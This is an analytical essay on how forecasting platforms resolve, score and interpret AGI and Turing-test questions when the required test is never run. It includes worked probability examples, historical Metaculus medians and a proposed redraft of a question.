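Until April 2023, Metaculus used Ambiguous for every question it couldn't settle. It now uses that label only when the facts are unclear because reports conflict, the relevant information is missing, or an expected source of data has disappeared. It uses Annulled when the facts are clear but the question isn't, usually because the writer overlooked a possible outcome or relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

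When nobody runs the test, the right label depends on what the question asks. If it asks whether an AI will pass a two-hour Turing test in 2027 and nobody holds one, the facts are clear and the answer is No, unless the question assumed the test would take place, in which case Annulled fits. If it asks whether an AI *able* to pass will exist in 2027, nobody knows the answer without a test, so Ambiguous fits better.

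A question that depends on a defunct contest could be Ambiguous or Annulled. If the question uses the contest only as a source of information about AI, the loss of that source suggests Ambiguous. If the question is about the contest's own medal, there is no answer to find. It wrongly assumed that the contest would continue, so Annulled fits better.

An unpublished result is harder to classify. If a laboratory admits that it ran the test but won't release the result, Ambiguous seems right, because an answer exists but outsiders don't know it. However, Metaculus lists the assumption that an organisation will provide information about an event among those that can fail, which suggests Annulled. Metaculus acknowledges that some cases fit more than one category. If the laboratory keeps the test itself secret, administrators can't tell whether anyone ran it.

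When a substitute test is disputed, the right resolution depends on whether people disagree about the question's wording or about the facts. Everyone can agree on what happened in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute experiment and still disagree about whether it satisfies the wording. Annulled fits that case because the problem is with the question. If people suspected that the organisers had faked the transcripts, the facts would be in doubt and Ambiguous would fit. While the question still has time to run, an administrator can also reject the substitute and wait for a better test.

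The choice between the two labels matters mainly to someone who later uses the outcome as evidence about AI, because an Ambiguous resolution leaves open whether a system had already qualified.

### Deadlines and distant horizons

Metaculus resolves a question when its criteria have been met or have "conclusively failed to be met". Failure is much easier to establish when the question has a deadline. Barnett's yes-or-no question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet closes on 31 December 2029, and in October 2025 its 525 forecasters put the chance of a pass at 85%. Metaculus lists a closing date of 1 January 2100 for his question about when an AI will pass a long, informed, adversarial test. If nobody has run either test by 2030, administrators will have to decide what to do with the first question but can leave the second open for another seventy years.

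A "when" question can also resolve before the event happens if its range is short. Metaculus asked when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly, with a range ending on 29 March 2022. The booster hadn't flown by then, so the question resolved to a date after the range. The two AGI questions don't close until about 2200, so a missing test would delay their resolution rather than cancel it, unless an administrator steps in.

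A deadline forces a decision about how to resolve a question but doesn't determine what that decision should be. Manifold users disagreed about a similar case after the racehorse Forte dropped out of the 2023 Kentucky Derby on the morning of the race. One user thought a market on whether Forte would win should have resolved as N/A, Manifold's term for cancellation, and another thought the answer was clearly No. The first user pointed out that horse-racing bets are normally void if the horse doesn't run, because bettors mostly care about which horse is fastest. But they thought a market created long before the race would be about whether the horse would both run and win.

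A question about a Turing test may ask whether somebody will test an AI and find that it passes, in which case a missing test means No. It may instead ask whether an AI would pass if tested, and then a missing test is a reason to annul the question. Many question titles don't make clear which is meant.

### Questions with no route to No

Metaculus sometimes allows questions that favour No because Yes requires a lot of proof, if there is a clear way to reach either answer. It warns against questions with no clear way to reach No, which can realistically end only as Yes or Annulled. These are biased because a forecaster who predicts 95% gets a good score if the answer is Yes and no score if the question is annulled.

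Questions about untested ability can easily be impossible to settle as No. Suppose a question asks whether an AI that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test will exist by the end of 2027. One pass would be enough for Yes. But if a model fails, another might have passed, possibly one that its developer hasn't released. Establishing that the answer is No would require testing every model, which nobody can do.

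The writer could fix this by stating that the question resolves No unless somebody provides good evidence for Yes. The writer could also ask whether a credible report of a pass will appear by the deadline. Without such a report, the answer is No, even if some model could have passed.

Manifold has a milder remedy for markets that nobody could ever resolve or that could only resolve one way. Under its *Guidance for running a market*, moderators can exclude them from the site's competitive leagues. The example is a market on whether AI will kill all humans, since nobody would be left to resolve it Yes.

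### What Metaculus has done before

Metaculus has cancelled at least three questions relevant to cases where a required test is never conducted. Its listings give the outcomes but not the administrators' reasons.

Metaculus resolved its question about the Loebner silver medal as Ambiguous in October 2021, probably because the contest no longer existed. Only five people had made forecasts, and their median was July 2031. Administrators could have left the question open in case somebody revived the prize, but if nobody did, the literal answer would have been a date after 2100, to which forecasters had given only a 0.5% chance. The Annulled label wasn't yet available, but Metaculus would probably use it today.

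Metaculus's *Will a 'Turing Test' for plant-based meat be passed* (2021) is the clearest precedent for a test that nobody runs, because its title adds "if such a test is conducted by April 2023". It had 162 forecasters and a community prediction of 55%. Metaculus annulled it, most likely because nobody had run a qualifying test. That would match Metaculus's general rule of annulling conditional questions when the condition turns out to be false. Neither AGI question has such an "if" clause.

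Metaculus can annul a question long before its closing date. *When will an AI program be better than humans* (2021), about AI making forecasts on Metaculus itself, was due to close on 31 December 2299. It was still open in October 2025, with an estimate of September 2031. By June 2026 Metaculus had annulled it, with the median at August 2032. One possible reason is a change to the site. In November 2024, for example, Metaculus retired one of its two combined forecasts, and a question that compared AI with that forecast would have lost its standard of comparison.

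A fourth question, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, had a deadline and a possible substitute. By December 2024 it had closed to new forecasts but had not been resolved, with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60%. It probably closed early because Metaculus used to recommend ending forecasts one-half to two-thirds of the way to the resolution date.

In the best-known result between that closure and 2026, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. "Silver" presumably refers to the Loebner medal. If so, and if administrators required reasonably well-informed judges, as they do for the weak AGI question, that result wouldn't count and the natural answer would be No. On the weak AGI question, administrators can reject the same result and leave the question open.

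These precedents suggest that the two AGI questions will probably stay open if nobody runs the Turing test. Both can resolve through a developer's statement or a vote, and neither depends on a particular organisation awarding a medal. Administrators would have a better reason to annul the questions if a condition became impossible to check for every new model, or if forecasters showed that they had interpreted the same question differently.

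### Refunds on Manifold

On Manifold, resolving a market N/A reverses every trade, so traders who sold their shares at a profit lose that profit, even if they sold years earlier.

An N/A resolution could be a serious problem for a long-running AGI market. Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test has had about 1.1 million mana in trades. If it resolved N/A in 2035, a trader who bought in 2024 and sold in 2025 would lose their gains because of a problem that arose ten years later.

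Dreev argues in Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that N/A should be a last resort. Traders will put less work into a market if they think it may be cancelled, and a dishonest creator can use cancellation to avoid losing. In dreev's example, someone creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets heavily on Yes. When no aliens arrive, the creator starts an argument about what "aliens" means and then proposes N/A as the fair solution.

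Dreev suggests that N/A may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whatever the true answer was. This condition doesn't seem to hold when a Turing test is never run. While AI is clearly too weak to pass, nobody objects to the lack of a test, and the market can resolve No. Disputes start when a model looks good enough to pass, so N/A would mostly cancel markets in which the traders betting on Yes had a strong case.

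Dreev would rather resolve an unclear market to a probability. If the creator thinks the evidence supports Yes at about 75%, each Yes share pays 0.75 mana and each No share pays 0.25. A commenter on the same Manifold page points out that "we don't know" is different from N/A, and suggests letting a panel of moderators start from the market price and change it if another figure seems fairer.

Dreev accepts N/A when the criteria specify it in advance, as in a market that is void if a candidate dies before an election. In May 2024, a notice apparently from Manifold, pasted into the comments on Astral Codex Ten, announced that creators would normally lose the power to choose N/A because it reverses profits. One creator objected that they had already promised traders N/A in several conditional markets. Manifold's moderators can still use N/A as a fallback.

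Another proposal would let traders buy "N/A shares", which would pay out if a market resolved N/A, so that nobody had to reverse earlier trades. Manifold users at one point gave the proposal a 5% chance of being introduced by the end of 2025.

### Splitting the money

Polymarket can pay both sides 50 cents per share instead of reversing trades. Polymarket Guide's *Understanding P3* limits this to cases with no objective, verifiable information, and says it is not for bad wording or as a compromise between angry traders. The even split also can't happen before the deadline, because the answer might still turn out to be Yes. A market on whether an AI will pass a named test by a certain date should therefore resolve No if nobody runs the test. A market on whether a capable but untested AI exists would be a better candidate for an even split.

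Polymarket's procedure also discourages people from claiming a Yes too early. Anyone can propose an answer by posting a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the answer is wrong or premature. According to Polymarket Guide, Polymarket sometimes gives refunds at its discretion after a disputed result, usually without changing the result.

Kalshi has more freedom. If nobody can determine the outcome, its rulebook allows it to pay each side according to the last traded price (Kalshi, 2025). If it considers that price unfair, a committee decides how to divide the money, and traders can't appeal. Kalshi can also postpone a contract's expiry if the event is cancelled or rescheduled, which would suit a delayed Turing test. It introduced these powers in November 2024 through a filing with the US regulator, *Position Accountability and Other Rulebook Changes* (Kalshi, 2024).

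In February 2026, Kalshi settled a contract at the last traded price after the rapper Cardi B danced at the Super Bowl halftime show but may not have sung. Kalshi couldn't determine whether this was a "performance", so it paid 26 cents for each Yes and 74 cents for each No, according to Fortune (2026). Polymarket's contract on the same event initially resolved Yes, and traders disputed it. The law firm Steptoe explains that Kalshi's payment didn't depend on what traders had paid, so someone who had bought No at 90 cents lost 16 cents on each contract. One trader who had backed Yes complained to the regulator. Everyone could watch the show, so the problem was the wording. Metaculus would probably have annulled an equivalent question.

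The table shows how much these rules can matter for two traders who each buy 100 Yes shares at 40 cents. One keeps the shares, and the other sells them at 70 cents, which is also the last price before trading stops. The figures ignore fees and treat Manifold's mana as dollars.

| Outcome | Trader who kept the shares | Trader who sold |
|---|---|---|
| Resolves No | Loses $40 | Keeps $30 profit |
| Manifold's N/A | Breaks even | Loses the $30 profit and breaks even |
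| Polymarket's even split | Gains $10 | Keeps $30 profit |
| Kalshi's last traded price | Gains $30 | Keeps $30 profit |

Long Bets, a site run by the Long Now Foundation, hosts the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor. *The Rules of Long Bets* requires one side to win and doesn't allow refunds or partial wins. Both bettors pay their stakes when they make the bet, and the money goes to charity. If they later disagree about who won, or if either has died, the foundation decides.

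The foundation is also supposed to organise the Turing test for the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, and no other test counts, according to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. If the foundation never held the test, Kapor would have a good claim to win, because no machine would have passed by the deadline. Kurzweil could reply that the foundation had denied him the chance to win. Unless the two men agreed on a winner, the foundation would have to choose one, even though the dispute would be partly its own fault.

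## What the forecast means when the test may never be run

Forecasters enter a probability long before the question is resolved, and the best probability to enter depends on what they expect the resolver to do if nobody runs the test. A forecaster might therefore do best to enter 24% on one question and 92% on another while holding the same beliefs about AI.

### What a proper scoring rule rewards

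Metaculus tries to keep its scoring "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The simplest proper rule is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 0.7 receives a penalty of 0.09 if the answer is Yes and 0.49 if it is No.

Suppose some questions end without a score. Let Y be the chance that a question resolves Yes and N the chance that it resolves No. The remainder, 1 − Y − N, is the chance that an administrator annuls it or closes it as Ambiguous. The expected penalty for a forecast p is

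Y(1 − p)² + Np²

The unscored cases add nothing to this, whatever the forecast. The penalty is smallest where its slope is zero, so −2Y(1 − p) + 2Np = 0, which gives

p = Y / (Y + N)

Under any proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability of Yes *given that the question resolves*, which can be far from the unconditional probability of Yes. This is because the expected score is the chance that the question resolves multiplied by the expected score if it does, and the forecast affects only the second of these.

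A market that refunds everyone works the same way. A trader who pays m for a Yes share gains 1 − m if the answer is Yes, loses m if it is No, and otherwise gets the money back. The trader breaks even on average when m equals Y / (Y + N).

### A worked example

Suppose a question is about whether an AI able to pass a two-hour Turing test will exist by some deadline, and a forecaster puts the chance at 0.8. If such a system exists, there is a 0.3 chance that somebody tests it and it passes. If none exists, there is a 0.1 chance that somebody tests a weaker system and it fails.

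| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A capable system exists and passes a test | 0.8 × 0.3 | 0.24 |
| A capable system exists and nobody tests it | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| No capable system exists and one fails a test | 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| No capable system exists and nobody runs a test | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |

The chance that there is no test is 0.56 + 0.18, or 74%, so the treatment of silence matters more than anything else.

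If a test that is never run counts as No, only the first row leads to Yes, and the best forecast is 24%. If it voids the question, only the first and third rows count, and the best forecast is 0.24 / 0.26, or about 92%. If the resolver judges capability directly and correctly, the best forecast is 80%. In a market that splits the money evenly when there is no result, a Yes share is worth 0.24 + 0.74/2, or 61 cents.

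A forecaster who doesn't know which rule the resolver will apply has to average over them. With even odds between counting an unrun test as No and annulling the question, Y is still 0.24 and N is 0.02 + 0.37, so the best forecast is 0.24/0.63, or 38%. A reader couldn't tell from that number that the forecaster thinks a capable system will probably exist.

The example assumes that tests give the right answer, that organisers publish every result, and that one failed test is enough to resolve the question No. The last assumption is strong, since another developer might have a better model. The example also assumes that forecasters care only about their expected score. A forecaster who wants to inform the public might enter 80% under any of the rules and accept a worse score.

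In this example, a resolution of No is only weak evidence that AI lacked the ability. If a missing test result counts as No, the question has a 76% chance of resolving No, including a 56% chance that it resolves No even though a capable system existed. So after a No, the chance that AI had the ability is still about 74%, slightly below the forecaster's initial 80%.

These differences may be visible on real questions. In October 2025, Barnett's Metaculus question about the Kurzweil–Kapor bet showed an 85% chance that an AI would pass by the end of 2029. A Manifold page from around that time showed 52% for the same test. The two sites have different users, which could explain the whole gap. But a forecaster who expected Metaculus to annul the question if the test never took place would also have a reason to give a higher probability there.

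### When developers announce only successes

The 92% forecast is higher than 80% because the forecaster thinks a capable system is more likely to be tested than an incapable one. An 80% chance that a capable system exists is odds of 4 to 1. A capable system is three times as likely to produce a result as an incapable one (0.3 against 0.1), so the odds of Yes among questions that resolve are 12 to 1, or about 92%.

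The rarity of tests doesn't distort the forecast by itself. Distortion arises only when capable and incapable systems have different chances of being tested. If both had a 1% chance, nearly every such question would be annulled, but the best forecast would still be 80%.

Developers have reasons to report results selectively. A laboratory can run a test in private, announce a pass and keep quiet about a failure. If no failure becomes public, N is zero and the best forecast is 100%, even for someone who thinks there is only a 5% chance that a capable system exists. This is because a forecast of Yes can't be scored as wrong when the question can only resolve Yes or be annulled.

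Independent testers who publish all their results would reduce the problem, and even a few published failures help. If half of the failures in the example became public, the best forecast would be 96% instead of 100%. But a reader would have to know how much more likely successes are to become public than failures to infer the forecaster's view of AI from that number, and nobody has good figures on that.

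Announcing only successes distorts the forecast much less if the question resolves No when no result is announced. A hidden failure and a published one then both resolve it No, so the best forecast stays at 24%. That number is a poor measure of what AI can do, but a laboratory can't raise it by hiding its failures.

### How a missing test moves a date

On a "when" question, a missing test makes the predicted date later. Suppose a capable system exists from the start of 2026 and tests then arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years. The chance that nobody has run a test after t years is e^(−0.2t), which falls to one half at t = ln 2 / 0.2, or about three and a half years. The median date of the test is therefore mid-2029. A reader who took this for the date the ability arrived would place the ability about three and a half years too late.

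Now suppose there is also a 30% chance that no test ever comes. The median is the point at which

0.3 + 0.7e^(−0.2t) = 0.5

This gives t = ln 3.5 / 0.2, or about 6.3 years, so the median moves to spring 2032 even though nothing about the AI has changed. The median becomes very sensitive to the chance of no test as that chance approaches one half.

| Chance that no test ever comes | Median date of the test |
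|---|---|
| 0% | Mid-2029 |
| 30% | Spring 2032 |
| 40% | December 2034 |
| 45% | December 2037 |
| 49% | 2045 |
| 50% or more | None |

If the chance that the test is never run is 50% or more, the forecast has no median, because there is no date by which the test is more likely than not to have happened. Other percentiles can be undefined for the same reason. One of Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 78% chance of AGI by 2100 and, when asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90%, answered "N/A". On Metaculus, a forecaster can put the remaining probability after the last date on the scale.

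The best median depends on how the question would end if the test were never run. If it would stay open until 2200 and then resolve to a date beyond its range, forecasters should place the 30% chance of no test beyond that range, which puts the median in spring 2032. If administrators would eventually annul the question, forecasters should ignore the cases with no test, and the best median is again mid-2029.

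The question can also resolve through a developer's statement or a panel vote. If there is a 50% chance that one of these comes within about seven years (a rate of 0.1 a year), the combined rate is 0.3 a year and the median moves from mid-2029 to spring 2028. The effect is larger with the 30% chance of no test, where adding the same route moves the median from spring 2032 to early 2029. With this route, the forecast has a median even if a test is impossible, because a statement or vote will probably come eventually.

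The two bundle questions complicate this because they resolve to the date of the first public report on the system, which may be years before the test. But people who organise a test in 2030 will probably use a 2030 model, and by then developers may have withdrawn the models of 2026. In that case the resolution date is close to the test date, and most of the delay remains.

Backdating also means that forecasters can sensibly put probability on dates that have passed. By October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the weak question would resolve to a date before 23 September 2026. As of December, that may still be reasonable, since the model that eventually qualifies may already be public.

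### How the medians have moved

The early figures in this table come from The Decoder's 2023 report, and most of the later ones come from dated copies of Metaculus pages.

| Date of forecast | Weak question | General question |
|---|---|---|
| About a year before the 2023 report | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | 2026 | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | 2033 |
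| 13 October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | No figure |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | November 2032 to February 2033 |
| By October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Before 2023, both medians moved to much earlier dates. They moved later during 2025, then earlier again in the second half of 2026. Between Metaculus' copy of 20 June 2026 and the October figures, the weak median moved nearly ten months earlier and the general median more than two years earlier.

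The general question's forecast distribution is wide throughout. In February 2025, its middle half ran from October 2026 to April 2038. By October 2026, it ran from March 2028 to October 2036, which is narrower but still more than eight years.

The headline figure for *AGI When?*, Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test, kept moving later. It was 2031 in Manifold's April 2025 copy and 2034 in May. Two copies stored in March 2026 show 2036 and 2038, and by May 2026 Manifold showed 2046.

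That figure is an expected year, meaning an average weighted by probability, so it isn't comparable with a Metaculus median. One trader noticed that the page showed 2031 while the options up to 2029 added up to 62%, which put the median in 2029 or earlier. The market's last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Money on that option raises the average a lot.

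The earlier example shows how strong this effect is. If a capable system exists from the start of 2026 and tests occur at a rate of 0.2 a year, the expected year is about 2031. If there is also a 30% chance that no test ever occurs, and that outcome is counted as 2049, the expected year is about 2036. To reach 2046, the chance of no test would have to be about 83%. Traders needn't believe the chance is anywhere near that high. The market's total trading volume was about 1.1 million mana in both the March and May copies, so a fairly small amount of betting may have moved the figure by eight or ten years.

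### Why the Metaculus dates moved

An expected testing delay could explain much of the weak question's path up to June 2026. If capable models exist and tests arrive at a constant rate, each year without a test moves the median one year later. If there is also a chance that no test will ever come, each year without one makes that more likely and moves the median by more than a year. In the example with a 30% chance, a year without a test moves the median from spring 2032 to early 2034. The weak question's median moved more than 16 months in just under a year, from Anthony's figure of 7 February 2027 to 23 June 2028.

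The Turing test question doesn't fit this explanation very well. Barnett's question about a long, informed, adversarial test should be the most sensitive to a testing delay, because it has no other conditions and a developer's statement can't resolve it. Yet its median moved only three months, from 7 February 2029 in February 2025 to 10 May 2029 in October, while the general question's median moved three and a half years. However, only four people joined the Turing test question in those eight months, so its median may have barely moved because hardly anybody was updating their forecast.

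Forecasters also put little probability on the test never happening. In February 2025, the Turing test question had only 1.5% of its probability on dates after the start of 2100. For the general question, Metaculus showed 1.7% after December 2199. These figures should have been much higher if forecasters thought the test might well never be run and expected the questions to stay open. They could be low because forecasters expected the questions to be annulled if there was no test, but it seems more likely that most hadn't considered that the test might never be run.

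Changed views about AI are the obvious alternative, and a good explanation for the forecast's fall in 2026, when no one had arranged a test and AI was advancing quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most were too slow, with superforecasters among the slowest. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years.

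The 2025 figures are harder to explain, because the AGI medians were moving later even though AI was already beating most forecasts. Todd writes that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would last, so forecasters may have become more cautious about AI and turned out to be wrong. Or they may have looked more closely at the criteria.

Those criteria include tasks that have little to do with conversation. A trader who bet on Manifold against weak AGI arriving by the end of 2025 cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, by contrast, argued in 2023 that the Turing test was the hardest condition. For the general question, the model car task could matter most, because progress in mathematics does little to help a robot assemble one.

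Forecasters may expect the general question to resolve some time after AI has the required abilities. As of October 2026, forecasters on a separate Metaculus question put the gap between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI at about 28 months. Adding that to the weak median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the *general* AI question. It would be strange for superintelligence to arrive before a system that can do what some humans can, unless the general question's date includes a wait for robotics or for the test. The comparison is rough because medians don't add exactly and only 357 people had forecast the gap, compared with about 1,900 for the general question.

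New forecasters are another possible cause. The number of forecasters on the general question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to about 1,800 in October, and recent forecasts get more weight. Even a few new forecasters can visibly move the median. Between 30 June and 18 July 2025, Anthony's weak question gained 18 forecasters and its median moved 12 weeks later. By 5 September, the question had gained 12 more and the median had moved back by 16 days. Existing forecasters who changed their minds could also account for some of that movement.

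Differences between groups of forecasters can easily be larger than any testing delay. Samotsvety's team was asked when AGI would be developed and told to follow the spirit of the definition, so its dates should be earlier than comparable resolution dates. But *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives the team's 50% date in January 2023 as 2041, ten years later than the general question's median that year.

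The range of available dates explains little of the 2025 movement. The general question's median had already reached 2033 by July 2025, and on 13 October the question still ran to December 2199. Metaculus seems to have shortened the range after that, which would tend to make the median earlier by leaving less room for very late dates. The shorter range might have contributed to the median's later drop, as might the edits that made both questions' criteria easier to satisfy.

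The median's fall in 2026 probably came mostly from changed expectations about AI, and its rise in 2025 probably had several causes, but the medians don't show how much each cause contributed. A forecaster who expects a capable model in 2027 and a test in 2030 can enter the same date as one who expects a capable model in 2030 and an immediate test. The community prediction combines both forecasts with those of people who read only the question's title.

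Users' stated reasons don't help much either. In late October 2025, Anthony's question displayed five "key factors" that users had proposed and voted on, none of which was about whether anyone would run the Turing test. The most popular were a Chinese war with Taiwan (27 votes) and an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna (22).

### How a resolution date became an AGI date

A forecast can quickly lose its conditions when it is reported, as in The Decoder's 2023 article. The headline is "Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026", and the opening sentence gives January 2026 as the date when there will be a weak human-like AI. Further down, the article reports that the community expected the existence of weak AGI to be "publicly announced" in January 2026, which is close to what the question asks.

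The word "by" also makes the median sound like a deadline, although a median of January 2026 means forecasters put half of the probability on later dates. The article describes the SAT and *Montezuma's Revenge* conditions of the weak question but leaves out its Turing test, so its readers could not tell that the date might depend on somebody organising one.

In a summary box in one version of the article, The Decoder wrote that the community expected human-like AI in early 2026, about 25 years earlier than it had expected a year before. By the article's figures, the forecast moved about 17 years in that time, from October 2042 to January 2026. The 25 years is roughly the change since early 2020, when the median was 2050.

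When a blog reposted The Decoder's article in July 2023, the person who posted it wrote that they were "still in the 2029 camp". But someone who expects AGI in 2029 doesn't necessarily disagree with a forecast about when a particular list of conditions will count as met.

Forum posts and campaign pages make similar conversions. The title of *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, from March 2023, doesn't mention testing or announcement. In the comments, one reader doubted that such forecasts were more reliable than chance, and another defended them as rough averages of what informed people think. PauseAI's *Timelines to AGI* is more careful, giving a 50% chance of weak AGI being "publicly known" by 2027, but it still lists this forecast under a question about when AGI will be *developed*, beside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's range of 2028 to 2043.

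The weak question was still open in January 2026, the date in the headline forecast. The forecasters may have been too optimistic about AI, but the open question doesn't establish that. A later test or vote could still backdate the answer, and forecasters who give an event a 50% chance of happening by some date should expect that date to pass without it half the time.

An accurate headline would have been something like "Forecasters see an even chance that an AI meeting four conditions will be reported by January 2026".

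### Forecasts that nobody may score for decades

These calculations all assume that forecasters are trying to maximise a score. The two AGI questions are due to close around 2200, so forecasters may wait a very long time for one. The weak question also lists a "spot scoring time" of 20 January 2020, two days after it opened. A spot score depends on the forecast standing at that moment, so forecasts entered since then don't affect it.

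A proper scoring rule gives an honest forecast the best expected score, but it doesn't make the forecast worth the work. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty for reporting p instead of the best forecast q is (Y + N)(p − q)². In the worked example, entering 80% instead of 92% adds a penalty of about 0.015 if the question is certain to resolve. If the question is annulled when the test is never run, the forecast has only a 26% chance of being scored, and the expected penalty drops to about 0.004. A long wait reduces it further for anyone who values points in 2040 less than points this year. Forecasters can earn more by spending the same time on a question that resolves next month.

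Markets partly solve this problem, since traders can sell at a profit before the question resolves. On *AGI When?*, dreev had bet heavily on "after 2025" and worried that the answer might be later than the market's last option. Another user suggested selling the shares in 2026. The chance to sell early gives traders a reason to keep up with the news, but it rewards them for predicting what other traders will pay. A trader who is sure that no one will run a test before 2049 may have to wait more than twenty years to be proved right.

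Questions with long horizons also give forecasters little feedback. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned 111 AI forecasting questions from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. An analysis of accuracy can use only those 69, which probably overrepresent questions with short horizons and questions with easily available answers. A good record on them would be some reason to trust Metaculus's AI forecasts over a year or two, but much less reason to trust its forecast on a question that might need an unscheduled Turing test to resolve.

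## Ways to write and score questions that avoid the problem

The most direct way to reduce the risk that a Turing test is never held is to schedule it in advance. The bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, which several AGI questions refer to, has an organiser and a final date.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor test

In Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor predicts that no machine will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil takes the other side. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

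The rules, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), put a committee of three in charge. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, take two of the seats and together choose the third member. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges mustn't know personally or by reputation. Each judge exchanges text messages with each foil and the computer for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. A full session has at least three trials.

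To pass, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils.

The ranking is the harder part. Suppose the computer imitates a human perfectly, so the judges rank the candidates at random and each calls only the lowest-ranked one a machine. The computer would then convince enough judges 84% of the time but pass the ranking only 9/16 of the time, or about 56%. The rules don't specify how many trials the computer has to pass. A perfect imitation would succeed 92% of the time if it had to pass at least one of three trials, but only 18% of the time if it had to pass all three. The committee would presumably decide, since it writes the detailed procedures.

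Either bettor, the third committee member or the Long Now Foundation can call a session before 2029. Whoever calls it supplies the computer, and a committee member who calls one must also find funding for it. The foundation can refuse to hold more than two of these early sessions, but the rules are written as if it will hold a final one in 2029.

The bet could end without any test if one bettor concedes, because the Long Now Foundation accepts any winner that both living bettors agree on. One trader on Manifold thought a concession was the most likely way for any of the related markets to resolve.

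If Kapor conceded, these questions could resolve differently. Manifold's market on whether Kurzweil will win depends only on the foundation's announcement, so it would resolve Yes. Barnett's Metaculus question is about whether an AI will complete the test, so it would most naturally resolve No if none had taken it.

### Preparing a system to pass

Even a test that takes place on schedule won't measure what AI can do if nobody prepares a system to pass it. In his argument for the bet, Kurzweil notes that the machine will need a fictional human history, because it can't pass if it is honest about its origins. Developers have little reason to build a machine that lies this well. A trader on Manifold concluded that nobody ever will, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms.

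A good prompt can greatly improve a model's performance without any retraining. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, adding a persona to the prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. An organiser who had tried only the minimal prompt would have badly underestimated the model.

The rules of the bet require somebody to "select or provide" one computer for each session but don't require anyone to prepare it well. A failure in 2029 would therefore show only that one machine failed with whatever preparation it had. An organiser who wanted to measure ability could pay a team to prepare the system, or test several systems and let outside teams enter their own.

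That costs more, but a funder who can afford only one test could still use it for ten forecasting questions, each about a different model. At the deadline, the funder draws one question at random and tests that model, and the platform annuls the other nine. The random draw avoids the usual bias from annulment because every model is equally likely to be tested. The forecaster in the earlier example, who thought a capable system was 80% likely to exist, should then enter 80%. However, each forecast has only a one-in-ten chance of being scored.

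### Writing the fallback in advance

A question writer who can't arrange a test can specify how the question will resolve if no one conducts it. Metaculus advises writers to consider fallback criteria in case a source stops publishing, and to name alternative sources if the first might not be available.

Some questions don't even specify a first source. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a Kalshi contract on whether a particular Claude model would be the "top-ranked AI model" on 30 April 2026. The rule didn't specify which leaderboard to use, and leaderboards can rank models differently on the same day. The researchers left the contract out of their experiment because the result depended on which ranking Kalshi chose.

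Naming a replacement source doesn't help if nobody runs any test, so the writer also has to say how the question resolves in that case. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* does this unusually well. If no AI had done it by the deadline and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market would resolve to its author's probability that an existing AI could do it. The author specified that the AI could have four months of one engineer's time, and promised not to trade. The market can therefore resolve based on ability even when there is no test, although the result then depends on one person's opinion.

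The Turing condition in Barnett's general AI question could use a similar clause. Here is one possible redraft:

> The system meets this condition when a public report shows that it passed a qualifying test. In a qualifying test, at least ten judges who don't work for the developer each question the system for two hours and a human for two hours, using text, images and audio files. The judges know that one of the two is a machine and try to identify it. The system passes if at least 40% of the judges pick it as the human. The organisers must announce the test beforehand and publish the result whatever it is. If nobody has published the result of a qualifying test by 31 December 2030, Metaculus will ask five named people whether any system that meets the other three conditions would be at least 90% likely to pass one, given a competent team to prepare it. They may use any evidence and must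 answer by 31 March 2031. If a majority says yes, that system meets this condition. If not, Metaculus will ask again each year until somebody publishes a result. If one of the five is unavailable, Metaculus will appoint a replacement.

With ten judges, a perfect imitation would pass about 83% of the time under this rule, and a system that convinces only one judge in five would pass about 12% of the time. Using more judges would separate the two better but cost more. The draft also replaces "reliably" with a number and makes failures harder to hide, since tests not announced beforehand don't count.

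The important change is the second paragraph, which specifies who acts, when, and what they have to decide, whereas nothing obliges Barnett's original committee to vote. The redraft is somewhat less objective, because after 2030 forecasters may have to predict what five people will think.

A yes-or-no question needs only a one-sentence fallback stating either that it resolves No if nobody publishes a result by the deadline or that Metaculus will annul it if nobody conducts a test.

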